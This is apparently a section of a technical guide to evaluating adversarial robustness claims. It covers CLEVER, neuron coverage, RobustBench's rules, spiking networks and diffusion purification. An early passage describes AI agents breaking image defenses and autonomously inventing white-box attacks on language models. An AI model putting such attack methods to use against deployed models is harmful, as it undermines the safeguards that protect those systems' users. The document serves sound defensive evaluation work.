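The best agent worked in four stages, much as a person would. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most successful model on the real code in this version of the study, got a working function from image to output for 31 of the 51 defenses. It made 22 of these differentiable, carried out a useful single-step attack on 13, and completed a successful PGD attack on 11. Most failures therefore came before any attack began, when the model had to untangle code and replace operations without gradients. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that version didn't have.

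Agents broke defenses much more often when the code was written to be easy to analyze. In the version published at a conference later in 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues report that their strongest combination of agents broke 87% of these simplified defenses but only 37% of the real ones. Results on the simplified defenses also poorly predicted results on the real ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 broke similar shares of the simplified defenses, 75% and 79%, but 13% and 30% of the real ones.

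The earlier version also gives some support to Tramèr and colleagues' view. When gradients existed but didn't point in a useful direction, the best agent never correctly worked out how to fix them, and fixing them is what makes an attack adaptive. However, all these figures are for models released in 2024 and 2025, so they probably understate what agents can do now.

*Claudini* (2026) suggests that attack design could be automated further. Agents developed white-box attacks against language models, using a library of existing attacks with their earlier results and a script that tested each new idea under a fixed computing budget. With no human involved, they proposed methods, tested them and built on the ones that worked. The resulting algorithms significantly outperformed more than 30 existing methods, as well as versions of those methods improved by an automatic tuning program. This shows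 that agents can invent attacks as well as apply known ones. However, the gain was in general attack algorithms, so it does not directly show whether agents can diagnose an unfamiliar image defense.

In the first AutoAdvExBench experiments, an automated attempt to break a defense cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model. At that price, an assessor can reasonably expect a new defense's designers to have tried an agent in addition to AutoAttack. If the agent fails to break the defense, the assessor should read the agent's log before drawing any conclusion, because an agent that never got the code to run hasn't tested the defense.

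## Checking metrics that do not search for adversarial examples

Searching for adversarial examples takes time, and the result depends on how good the search was. A proxy metric is meant to indicate robustness without such a search. Evaluators compute it from something easier to observe, such as the model's gradients or the activity of its neurons.

These metrics are attractive partly on principle. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) argues that robustness is a property of the network, so its measurement should not depend on the choice of attack. It notes that adversarial training can make a network resist the attack used in training but leave it vulnerable to others. Mathematical proofs need no attack either, but exact ones are slow. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) mentions that verifying a single input on a network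 of a few hundred neurons can take hours.

Measured robust accuracy is at least an upper bound on true robust accuracy, but a proxy score has no such guarantee. A proxy is valid only if the quantity it measures rises and falls with robustness, which has to be demonstrated. Later work found that this connection was unreliable or missing for two well-known proxies, CLEVER and neuron coverage.

### How CLEVER turns gradients into a distance

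CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) estimates how much an attacker must alter an image before the classifier's answer can change.

A classifier computes a score for every class and picks the class with the highest one. Let $c$ be the class it picks for the image $x_0$ and $j$ a rival class. The margin is the difference between their scores:

$$g_j(x) = f_c(x) - f_j(x).$$

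The answer can switch to $j$ only when the margin falls to zero. How quickly it can fall depends on its gradient. Let $L_j$ be the largest gradient norm, or steepest slope, of the margin anywhere within a radius $R$ of the image. A change $\delta$ inside that radius then leaves a margin of at least

$$g_j(x_0 + \delta) \ge g_j(x_0) - L_j \lVert \delta \rVert.$$

The right-hand side stays above zero as long as $\lVert \delta \rVert$ is less than $g_j(x_0)/L_j$. Taking the most dangerous rival class gives the score:

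$$\text{CLEVER}(x_0) = \min\left( \min_{j \neq c} \frac{g_j(x_0)}{L_j},\; R \right).$$

If the margin is 2 and the largest gradient norm is 4, the attacker has to move at least 2/4 = 0.5. The bound is capped at $R$ because $L_j$ describes slopes only within $R$. Which gradient norm to use depends on how the attacker's distance is measured. For $\ell_2$ it is the gradient's Euclidean length, and for $\ell_\infty$ it is the sum of the absolute slopes, since the attacker can change every pixel at once and gains from each change.

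With the true $L_j$, this is a theorem, and the result is a genuine lower bound on $r(x_0)$, the smallest adversarial perturbation. But nobody can check the slope at every point around an image. An ImageNet photograph, at the size these networks use, has 150,528 values, so the region around it has 150,528 dimensions. Weng and colleagues therefore estimate $L_j$ from random samples:

1. Draw 1,024 random points within $R$ of the image, compute the gradient norm at each, and keep the largest.
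2. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This is one of the three families of curves that extreme-value theory allows for the maximum of many random draws, and the one whose values have a finite upper end.
4. Use that upper end as the estimate of $L_j$.

The third step is meant to correct for the samples missing the steepest point. If the largest sampled norm is 3.7, the fitted curve might end at 4, and the score is again 0.5. But if a narrow region that no sample came near has a gradient norm of 8, the true guarantee is only 0.25, half the score. Missing a steep region always makes the network look more robust than the formula warrants.

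These settings require 512,000 gradients for one image and one rival class, while PGD with 100 steps and ten random starts requires 1,000 gradients. CLEVER is faster than exact verification but slower than an ordinary attack.

### What the original experiments showed

Weng and colleagues tested CLEVER on eleven networks, four each for CIFAR-10 and MNIST (a set of handwritten digits) and three for ImageNet. They compared the scores with the distances at which two attacks found adversarial examples. The attacks were an iterative version of FGSM and Carlini and Wagner's minimum-norm attack, usually called CW.

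Some results were encouraging. Most scores were below the attack distances, as a lower bound should be. When the team added bounded ReLU, a defense that caps each neuron's output, to a CIFAR-10 network, the average $\ell_2$ score dropped from 0.072 to 0.045 and the average CW distance dropped from 0.195 to 0.159, so the defense did not help by either measure.

Other results in the same paper are harder to reconcile with a lower bound. For Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, the score exceeded the distance of an adversarial example that CW had already found for up to 25% of the images. The team describes the excess as fairly small in these cases, but it was not small on every network. When the attacker aimed for the runner-up class, usually the easiest target, the average $\ell_2$ score was above the average CW distance on three of the eight smaller networks. On one of them, a CIFAR-10 network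 with a single hidden layer, the average score was 0.599 and the average CW distance was 0.262. Lower bounds cannot average more than the distances of actual adversarial examples for the same images, so many of these scores must have been too high to be lower bounds.

The team also found that the reverse Weibull curve fitted the sampled maxima for nearly every image. This supports the choice of curve, but it doesn't show that the samples came near the steepest region.

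### Goodfellow's staircase

In a short reply to the CLEVER paper, *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and constructs a network on which the estimate fails completely.

The construction starts with an ordinary undefended network $g$ and puts a rounding step in front of it:

$$f(x) = g(h(x)), \qquad h(x) = \frac{\text{ceil}(cx)}{c}.$$

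Here $\text{ceil}$ rounds up to the next whole number. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and $c = 255$, the function $h$ rounds each value up to the next multiple of 1/255. Its graph is a staircase, flat except at the jumps, and a random point almost never lands on one. Every sampled gradient is therefore zero, and the score is computed as if the network were constant.

In the worked example, the margin is still 2 but the estimated $L_j$ is now 0. The quotient has no finite value, so the score rises from 0.5 to its cap, which Weng and colleagues set at $R = 5$. The network's real robustness has barely changed. Standard image files already store brightness in 256 levels, so the staircase does not change such images, and the network gives them the same answers as before. If one of these images was an adversarial example at a distance of 0.6, it remains one.

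CLEVER's theory covers only functions without jumps, so one could object that it does not apply to the staircase. Goodfellow anticipates this by replacing each jump with a steep ramp. The function then meets the theory's condition, but as the ramps get narrower, the chance of sampling a point on one approaches zero.

Goodfellow also argues that the condition never strictly holds in practice. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so any function it computes either stays constant or changes in small jumps. This is usually harmless, but some neurons can saturate until the computer rounds their gradient to zero, which has the same effect as the staircase. The evaluator gets no warning when this happens, and so cannot tell a robust network from a failed estimate.

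The staircase is an example of gradient masking. CLEVER doesn't depend on any particular attack, but like most white-box attacks, it depends on gradients, so a defense that disables PGD by flattening the gradients will also tend to get a high CLEVER score.

### What the reply repairs

Weng and colleagues answered in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, mainly by proposing BPDA, the technique that attackers use against shattered gradients. The evaluator ignores the rounding step when sampling gradients, which works because rounding changes the image very little.

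They tried it on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet network, with 100 images and two such steps. One reduced each color channel from 8 bits to 3, a coarser staircase than Goodfellow's, and the other was JPEG compression. The masked networks no longer got inflated scores. For randomly chosen target classes, the average score was 0.356 without either step, 0.262 with the reduced colors and 0.278 with JPEG.

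BPDA repairs the score only when the evaluator knows which operation hides the gradient and has a smooth substitute for it, so Weng and colleagues go too far in concluding that this safely eliminates the concern. It does not help when masking arises by accident and nobody notices. It is also unclear how to apply BPDA to a defense such as k-Winners-Take-All, which creates jumps in every layer and so has no single step to skip. An evaluator who has to study the defense and choose a substitute needs much the same knowledge as the designer of an adaptive attack, which removes much of the convenience of an attack-independent score.

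Their other arguments are weaker. They note that CLEVER uses the network's raw scores, which avoids saturation in the final layer, but Goodfellow's example concerned saturated units inside the network. They suggest that the staircase is mainly a problem for black-box attackers, who estimate gradients by comparing outputs at nearby points. But the exact derivative of a flat step is also zero, so even an evaluator with white-box access has to replace the step.

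The same paper introduces a second-order CLEVER score, which takes into account how fast the slope itself can change. Write $\gamma$ for the margin, $b$ for the gradient norm at the image and $a$ for the largest curvature within $R$. The margin after a change of size $d$ is at least $\gamma - bd - \tfrac{1}{2}ad^2$, which reaches zero at

$$d = \frac{-b + \sqrt{b^2 + 2a\gamma}}{a}.$$

With $\gamma = 2$, $b = 3$ and $a = 4$, this gives $(-3 + 5)/4 = 0.5$. The estimate of $a$ again comes from random sampling, and a staircase has no curvature between its jumps, so the same counterexample applies. Li and colleagues nevertheless give the second-order score four stars, their top grade, in their review of robustness indicators, and the original CLEVER three. The ability to handle non-differentiable input steps comes from BPDA, and Weng and colleagues demonstrated it with first-order scores, but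 the review attributes it to the second-order version.

### Neuron coverage and its variants

Neuron coverage comes from software engineering. Programmers often measure what share of a program's statements their tests execute, because a test cannot reveal a fault in a line that never runs. This is of little use for a neural network, since nearly every input runs the same lines of code. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore proposed counting neurons. For a test set $T$ and a network with a set of neurons $N$,

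$$NC(T) = \frac{\#\{\, n \in N : \text{out}(n, x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T \,\}}{|N|},$$

where $\text{out}(n,x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ for input $x$ and $t$ is a threshold that the tester picks. On three MNIST networks, the complete test set of 10,000 digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons.

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports coverage of 95.1% for a 56-layer ResNet at a threshold of 0, but only 1.3% at 0.75.

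Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, wanted finer measures. They run the training data through the network and record the lowest and highest output of every neuron. They then look at where the outputs for the test data fall in relation to that range. Three of their measures later found their way into robustness evaluations:

- **k-multisection coverage** divides each neuron's training range into $k$ equal sections and gives the share of all these sections that the test inputs reach.
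- **Boundary coverage** looks at the two regions outside each neuron's range, one below the lowest training output and one above the highest, and gives the share of these regions that the test inputs reach.
- **Strong activation coverage** counts only the upper regions. It is the share of neurons that some test input pushes above their highest training output.

Suppose a tester runs a set of images through a network with ten neurons. Seven neurons exceed the threshold at least once. The tester divides each neuron's training range into five sections, and the images reach 32 of the 50 sections. Three neurons rise above their training range for at least one image, and one falls below it.

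| Measure | Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Original neuron coverage | 7 of 10 neurons | 70% |
| k-multisection ($k = 5$) | 32 of 50 sections | 64% |
| Boundary | 3 + 1 of 20 outer regions | 20% |
| Strong activation | 3 of 10 neurons | 30% |

None of these calculations uses the correct labels, so all four figures could be the same even if the network had misclassified every image in the set.

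### Does coverage measure how thorough a test was?

People have used coverage to support two different claims. The first is that a test set with high coverage tests the model thoroughly and has a good chance of exposing its faults. The second is that coverage indicates how robust the model is. The first claim is more modest and closer to what the inventors intended.

Ma and colleagues supported coverage metrics by adding adversarial examples to ordinary test sets. For one MNIST network, this raised boundary coverage from 9.1% to as much as 16.2%. They concluded that higher coverage potentially indicates a higher chance of finding defects. But the enlarged test set had 20,000 images instead of 10,000, and adding images of any kind can never lower coverage. A fair comparison would also have measured coverage after adding 10,000 ordinary images instead of the adversarial ones.

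Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) made this comparison in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* for another DeepGauge measure, which counts the different combinations of most active neurons. Adding ordinary images raised the count almost exactly as much as adding adversarial ones. They describe the measure as nearly equivalent to counting the samples.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the claim more directly. They modified the PGD and CW attacks to also activate neurons more evenly, with an adjustable weight on this extra goal. They used the attacks to generate 2,095 test sets of 100 images each, for eight networks that recognized objects, read digits or steered cars. For every combination of network, attack and four coverage thresholds, they calculated the correlation between coverage and attack success. Only 2 of the 64 correlations were strongly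 positive, while 33 were negative. At a threshold of 0.2 under the CW attack, the correlation was −0.23 for one MNIST network and 0.76 for a similar one.

Average attack success fell from 65% with no weight on coverage to 35% with the largest weight. The generated images also tended to look less natural as coverage rose. Part of the drop in success is expected, because an attack with two goals usually does worse at each. As the team acknowledges, the experiment therefore doesn't prove that coverage is worthless, but it does show that a tester who aims for coverage can easily end up with a test set that finds fewer faults.

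Structural coverage criteria divide a network's behavior into small regions. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), a short exploratory paper, reports that adversarial examples are spread throughout these regions, while natural images are sparse there. This could explain the failure, because reaching a region once with a natural image gives no assurance about the adversarial examples in it. According to Yan and colleagues' summary, the paper also suggests that earlier coverage-guided tools found faults because they searched for adversarial inputs, not because they reached high coverage.

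*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) adds that high coverage may only mean that the test images share the training images' biases. A network that has never learned to recognize something has no neurons for it, so coverage will not reveal the gap. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) compared several criteria and found many of them insensitive to how varied a test set was and how many defects it detected.

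Neural Coverage, a 2023 refinement of the idea, also takes into account how neurons in a layer vary together. But *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* argues that it violates two basic requirements of a coverage measure. Adding a test should never reduce coverage, and the order of the tests should not affect it.

### Does coverage indicate robustness?

The claim about models has even less support. Yan and colleagues tested it on eight networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. In each of ten rounds, they added 250 images to the training set, chosen to raise coverage the most, and retrained the network. If coverage led to robustness, each version should have been more robust than the last. Coverage rose steadily, but none of the eleven attack measures improved steadily.

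They then calculated rank correlations between twelve coverage measures and the eleven attack measures. A correlation of 1 means two measures rank the networks in the same order, and −1 means they rank them in reverse order. None of the 132 correlations was stronger than 0.4 in either direction.

Retraining on images from coverage-guided tools made most networks better at classifying such images but gave them almost no protection against PGD. Excluding one network whose training failed, the retrained networks had an accuracy of 0% to 1.1% under PGD, compared with 9.6% to 50.6% for networks with PGD-based adversarial training. A gradient attack altered to change coverage as little as possible still succeeded almost every time, so an attacker doesn't need to activate neurons that the tests missed.

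*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) based the conclusion in its title on 100 trained networks. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication of Yan and colleagues' work, also found that gradient-based testing was better than coverage-guided testing.

### Coverage among the AISafety metrics

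Despite these results, coverage became part of robustness evaluation. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao et al., 2021) presents 23 metrics and an open-source platform, AISafety, that computes them. The metrics include the three DeepGauge measures and three that rate how visible a perturbation is. Most of the others describe the model's behavior: its accuracy and confidence under attack, its errors on images with blur or snow, and the effects of adding a defense. The rest concern the model's internal structure, such as how much its neurons react to adversarial examples.

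Guo and colleagues list coverage under the quality of the test data, which fits the claim about thoroughness. But they also write that high boundary and strong activation coverage indicate a model that meets many unexpected inputs and cannot handle them well. This treats coverage as a measure of the model, so a high figure becomes a sign of weakness instead of thorough testing.

In their own CIFAR-10 results under PGD, an undefended network had 0% accuracy and 27.8% boundary coverage, while their most robust network had 55.5% accuracy and 6.2% coverage. This fits their interpretation that lower coverage indicates greater robustness. But under NAttack, a black-box attack, the undefended network's coverage was only 6.9%, slightly lower than the 7.1% of an adversarially trained network. An evaluator relying on coverage would have judged these two networks about equally robust, although their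 accuracies under the same attack were 0% and 35.8%.

The k-multisection figures can mislead in the other direction. Under PGD, coverage was 93.2% for the undefended network, which misclassified every attacked image, and 83.2% for the most robust one. Anyone who took high coverage as a sign of a good model would choose the undefended network.

Another of the 23 metrics, empirical boundary distance, estimates a distance directly, but it can rank networks in the wrong order. It moves an image in a set of random directions until the model's answer changes, takes the shortest of these distances, and averages over many images. On CIFAR-10 it worked fairly well, giving 3.5 for the undefended network and 9.0 to 10.0 for four defended ones. On ImageNet, however, the undefended network scored 35.2 and a network with PGD-based adversarial training scored only 18.1, even though accuracy under PGD was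 0% for the undefended network and 5.5% for the trained one. This is probably because a small number of random directions will rarely include the short route that a deliberate attack finds.

Li and colleagues rate all three coverage measures as unrelated to adversarial robustness but still recommend using them to check an evaluation, arguing that fuller testing makes its result more credible. Harel-Canada and colleagues' results cast doubt on even this use, at least for the original measure. If tests with higher coverage do not tend to find more faults, high coverage is a poor reason to trust a test that found few.

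### Newer proxies

Researchers keep proposing scores that do not depend on attacks. One is the Robustness Difference Index (RDI), which Song and colleagues presented at the UAI conference in 2025. It borrows from methods for judging how well data fall into clusters. RDI compares distances within a class with distances between classes, using the feature vectors, or lists of numbers, by which a network represents its inputs internally. Song and colleagues validated RDI against attack success rates and found that it correlated with them better than earlier proxies did. They also reported that it took about a thirtieth as long as an evaluation with PGD.

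This is better evidence than coverage had, because the comparison is with actual attacks, but it is only as reliable as those attacks. If PGD fails on a network that masks its gradients, a proxy that also gives the network a high score will appear confirmed. Good separation between classes also doesn't guarantee that the nearest error is far away. Undefended networks often separate ordinary images very well, but a small perturbation can still move an image from one cluster to another.

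The neuron cover change rate (NCCR), also from 2025, measures how much the outputs of selected neurons change when the input is perturbed. Smaller changes count as greater robustness. Its designers tested it on image recognition and speaker recognition models. They also used it to detect adversarial inputs, which they found less stable than ordinary ones.

This is closer to robustness than coverage is, since it compares an input with an altered version. But the size of an internal change does not determine its effect on the answer. Neuron activations can change a great deal without affecting the final layer's output, and a small change can push an image across a nearby decision boundary. CLEVER divides the margin by the slope for this reason.

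### How to test a proxy

An assessor who finds a proxy in a robustness report can test it in three ways.

Evaluators should compare the metric with strong attacks, including AutoAttack and any available adaptive attacks, and should include networks that mask their gradients. The two TRADES networks from the previous section would make a good test case, because ten-step PGD and AutoAttack ranked them in opposite orders. A useful proxy should agree with AutoAttack and rank the ordinary network higher.

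A proxy can correlate strongly with robust accuracy across a mixed group of networks and still not help anyone choose between two defenses. Suppose someone tests five undefended networks with a robust accuracy of 0% and five adversarially trained ones with 40% to 55%. A proxy that gave every undefended network a 1 and every adversarially trained one a 2 would correlate very strongly, but it would score all the defended networks the same. The assessor should therefore also check the correlation within each group. If the proxy is meant to be a lower bound, the assessor has to compare it with attack distances image by image, not just on average, because an adversarial example closer than the score disproves the bound for that image.

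One way to find a counterexample to a metric is to change the network without changing its answers and check whether the metric's score changes. Goodfellow's staircase does this for 8-bit images. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by 100 is another such change. CLEVER passes this test because the margin and the gradient grow by the same factor, so their quotient stays the same.

Coverage fails an even simpler test because it can change while the network's answers stay the same. If we add ten neurons to the ten-neuron network that are always active but have no connection to the output, every answer stays the same, but the original coverage rises from 7 of 10 neurons (70%) to 17 of 20 (85%). Boundary coverage falls from 4 of 20 regions (20%) to 4 of 40 (10%) because the added neurons never leave their training range.

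An assessor can test a metric by trying to raise its score without raising robustness. This involves training a network or choosing its data to improve the score, then attacking the result. A counterexample found this way may look contrived, but developers have good reason to optimize for a metric when they know it will decide a ranking. Yan and colleagues' ten rounds of retraining tested coverage in this way, and it failed. For a gradient-based score, the assessor can reward small gradients during training, then use a gradient-free attack to check whether the network has become more robust or has only masked its gradients.

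A proxy that passes all three tests can still save work, for instance by helping testers choose which of fifty training runs to attack first. Weng and colleagues also propose using CLEVER to judge whether to keep looking for a stronger attack. A score far below the distance that an attack achieved may mean that a stronger attack exists, but it could also mean that the estimate is too cautious, and only further searching can show which is true.

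## Checking that the method works across architectures and defenses

An attack that is strong on one network may be weak on another, or may not run on it at all. Judging universality therefore means checking whether the method runs on every model in the comparison, whether it is equally strong on each, and whether differences in score come only from the architecture or defense under study.

A method that runs but has lost its strength is more dangerous than one that cannot run, because the tester gets a normal-looking robust accuracy instead of an error message.

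### What common methods assume

Researchers designed most evaluation methods for ordinary image classifiers, which have gradients that guide an attack, always give the same answer for the same image, and compute that answer in one pass from input to output. Each of these properties is missing in some systems.

| Assumption | Methods that need it | Systems that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Useful gradients | PGD, most of AutoAttack, CLEVER | Spiking networks, heavily quantized networks, filters that round the input |
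| Deterministic output | Any test that checks each altered image once | Defenses that add random noise |
| A single forward pass | Exact gradient calculation at a reasonable cost | Defenses that clean the image or adjust the model step by step |
| A particular internal structure | Neuron coverage, some attacks on spiking networks | Networks built from other components |

Attacks that read only the predicted label need only one of these in practice, stable answers, so they run on almost any model. But they usually find fewer adversarial examples than gradient attacks on ordinary networks, so using them everywhere lets a tester cover more models but usually weakens the test on ordinary networks.

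### RobustBench's admission rules

The RobustBench leaderboard avoids the problem by restricting which models may enter. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set three conditions:

- **The model's gradients must in general not be zero.** Otherwise the tester has to fall back on weaker gradient-free attacks, or on BPDA with a substitute chosen for that defense, which is hard to standardize.
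- **The forward pass must be fully deterministic.** Averaging over random draws often works but is sometimes not enough. A randomized model can also classify the same image differently from one run to the next, so robust accuracy itself needs a new definition.
- **The forward pass must not contain an optimization loop.** Computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or extremely expensive, and attacks on these defenses usually need hand-made losses.

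The team argues that defenses outside these limits often make attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They prefer a reliable evaluation to one that accepts every defense but might drastically overestimate the robustness of some. They also admit that the limits may bias the leaderboard, and promise to lift them if reliable standard tests become available.

The rules exclude many defenses. For example, the leaderboard can't help someone choose between an adversarially trained network and one with a randomized image-cleaning step, because only the first can appear on it. The team acknowledges that some methods that prove robustness also rely on randomization. When the paper came out, every model in RobustBench's downloadable collection was also a variant of ResNet or WideResNet, two related convolutional designs. No rule required this, but AutoAttack's good record on those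 models gave little evidence of how well it works on other architectures.

### Spiking and quantized networks

Spiking networks show most clearly how an attack can lose its strength without anyone noticing. A spiking neuron adds up its inputs over several time steps and sends a pulse when the total passes a threshold. Its output is either 0 or 1, so its exact derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold. Designers train these networks by substituting a smooth curve for the derivative, called a surrogate gradient, and attackers do the same. A common choice is

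$$g(u) = \frac{\alpha}{2\left[1 + (\tfrac{\pi}{2}\alpha u)^2\right]},$$

where $u$ is the neuron's distance from its threshold and $\alpha$ sets how sharp the curve is. A sharp curve is closer to the true jump but almost vanishes away from it. At $u = 1$, the gradient is 0.092 for $\alpha = 2$ and only 0.010 for $\alpha = 20$.

In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) adjust the sharpness during the attack, separately for each neuron, time step and image. They compare this method, ASSG, with earlier ones on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with different types of neuron. The table gives attack success rates at a budget of 8 brightness levels, with the same search algorithm throughout.

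| Source of the gradient | Leaky integrate-and-fire neurons | Parallel spiking neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Firing rates (BPTR) | 66.9% | Cannot run |
| Firing rates and timing (HART) | 79.5% | 43.4% |
| Surrogate used in training | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| ASSG | 88.4% | 98.6% |

BPTR cannot run on the parallel neurons because they have no fixed threshold or reset. HART can, but a tester who used it on both networks would conclude that the one with parallel neurons was much more robust. ASSG breaks that network almost completely, which makes it the less robust of the two. HART had been the best of the earlier methods on the leaky neurons, so good results on one kind of neuron did not predict good results on the other. ASSG isn't the best everywhere either, since HART did slightly better when the input was converted into random pulses.

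*Attacking the Spike* (2022) found that the choice of surrogate greatly affected attack success and that the worst choice varied between experiments. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that reusing the training surrogate can give a false sense of security, so it runs each attack with a set of surrogates until one succeeds. This may not be enough for newer defenses. In *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Wang et al. move neurons away from their thresholds, which makes gradients sparser, and also make firing random, so a tester has to deal with both poor gradients and outputs that vary between runs.

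Quantized networks store and compute numbers with fewer bits to save memory and energy. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that the rounding can mask their gradients even though adversarial examples made on a full-precision copy still work. This doesn't always happen. *AERIAL* (2026) tested 8-bit networks that decode brain signals and found that accuracy was about 22.5% when the attack used the quantized network's own gradients and about 22.7% with the full-precision version's, so the direct attack was no weaker.

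The effect of coarser rounding is less certain. In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025), 2-bit and 4-bit image networks were more accurate than full-precision ones at small perturbation budgets, but their accuracy fell faster as the budget grew. The paper attributes the early advantage to real protection against small changes, but weakened gradients could also contribute. A tester can check whether they do by repeating *AERIAL*'s comparison at every bit width.

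### What robust accuracy means for a randomized defense

A randomized defense has a probability of failure for each altered image $x'$:

$$p(x') = \Pr_{\phi}\big[F(\phi(x')) \neq y\big],$$

where $\phi$ is one random draw of the defense, such as one sample of added noise. Suppose an attacker finds an $x'$ with $p = 0.2$. A tester who submits it once will record it as harmless 80% of the time. But an attacker who may submit it ten times will fail every time with a probability of only $0.8^{10}$, or 10.7%. If the defender instead runs the model on 11 draws and takes the majority answer, that answer is right 98.8% of the time. One image and one defense thus give 80%, 10.7% or 98.8%, depending on the rule.

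The right rule depends on the threat model. Ten attempts make sense for a face-recognition login, where an attacker needs only one success. A majority vote is a different defense, which takes more compute. Two scores are comparable only if the testers used the same rule and the same number of draws.

The attacker also has to find an image with a high $p$. Expectation over Transformation, the standard method, averages the gradient over $N$ draws:

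$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_{x'} L\big(F(\phi_i(x')), y\big).$$

This average is noisy with few draws, and even with many draws the gradients can cancel. Suppose brightening a pixel fools the model on half of the draws and darkening it fools the model on the other half. The average gradient is then zero, so the attack leaves the pixel unchanged, although changing it in either direction would give $p = 0.5$. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) calls this a gradient dilemma. Its attack estimates which draws share a weakness and gives those draws more weight in the average.

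### Diffusion purification

Most of the recent argument about randomized defenses concerns diffusion purification, which breaks all three of RobustBench's rules or comes close. A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps. DiffPure, the best-known purifier, uses such a model to clean images before an ordinary classifier sees them. It first adds noise to the input,

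$$x_t = \sqrt{a}\, x + \sqrt{1-a}\; z,$$

where $z$ is random noise and a smaller $a$ means more of it. The noise is meant to drown the attacker's small change but leave the main content visible. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier labels the result.

The amount of noise is a compromise between robustness and clean accuracy. *ADBM* (2024) reports that raising DiffPure's noising steps from 100 to 150 increased robust accuracy from 42.2% to 49.0% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.4% to 87.9%.

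To attack a diffusion purifier, an attacker has to compute a gradient through dozens of runs of a large network, which takes more memory than testers usually have. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists this as one reason AutoAttack failed on purifiers, along with vanishing or exploding gradients and randomness. Early evaluations therefore used shortcuts. According to *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), most designers regarded BPDA as the strongest available attack, and they usually computed its gradient as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this approximation works for JPEG compression and simple blurring but not for diffusion purifiers, because they substantially change even clean images. DiffPure's designers used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation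 for the gradient, but the accuracy of that gradient depends on the numerical solver.

Later testers computed the full gradient by checkpointing, which stores only the image at each step and recalculates the rest when needed. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) reports faults in this code too. Some implementations probably ran the diffusion model at slightly different time steps when computing the gradient, because a software library rounded the times. Others averaged over too few draws. For purifiers that use the original image as a guide during cleaning, existing code ignored the guide's effect on the gradient.

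The team first corrected only the gradients and kept the old rule of checking each altered image once. DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 62.1% to 48.1%, even though their attack took only 10 steps and earlier work used up to 100. They then ran longer attacks and purified each image ten times. The table shows the share of images classified correctly all ten times and the share classified correctly by majority vote. GDMP is a guided purifier, and every row except BPDA uses the corrected gradients.

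| Attack | DiffPure, all ten | DiffPure, majority | GDMP, all ten | GDMP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.8% | 72.3% | 27.7% | 53.5% |
| AutoAttack | 17.2% | 39.5% | 7.0% | 16.8% |
| DiffAttack | 15.6% | 39.5% | 3.9% | 14.5% |
| DiffHammer | 10.2% | 38.3% | 7.8% | 25.4% |

Under majority vote, replacing BPDA with correct gradients lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy by 33 points. The evaluation rule matters about as much as the gradient. With AutoAttack, DiffPure's robust accuracy is more than twice as high under majority vote as under the ten-purification test.

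Wang, Fu and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about the number of draws. For 46.3% of the images they attacked through DiffPure, the result depended on the draw, and testing each image once overestimated robustness to ten submissions by 17.9 points. The baseline needs the same rule, because part of the apparent damage in a ten-draw test comes from the defense's own randomness. In their tests without an attack, DiffPure classified 91.0% of images correctly on an average draw but only 76.6% on all ten.

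Wang, Fu and colleagues argue that averaging gradients fails and that a selective attack is necessary. Kassis and colleagues reply that a standard attack works once the gradients are correct, because the purifier is a neural network and the attack can steer its output. The majority-vote results support Kassis and colleagues, since DiffHammer's advantage on DiffPure is three images out of 256 and it does clearly worse on GDMP. They attribute the differences in the ten-purification test to chance, which is less convincing for DiffPure, where DiffHammer broke 18 more images than AutoAttack. A selective attack ought to help most when fooling a single draw is enough, so a careful tester would run both attacks.

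MimicDiffusion, a newer purifier, shows how much a missing gradient can distort a robustness score. It generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide, so an attack that ignores the guide's gradient gets no useful information about how to change the image. The designers reported 92.7% robust accuracy. Kassis and colleagues restored the gradient and measured 2.7%, but they counted an image as robust only if it survived all 128 purifications. An image that fooled the defense on just 2% of purifications would pass that test only 7.5% of the time. The majority-vote accuracy, 25.8%, is a fairer comparison with the original claim and is still far below it.

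### Defenses that optimize while they run

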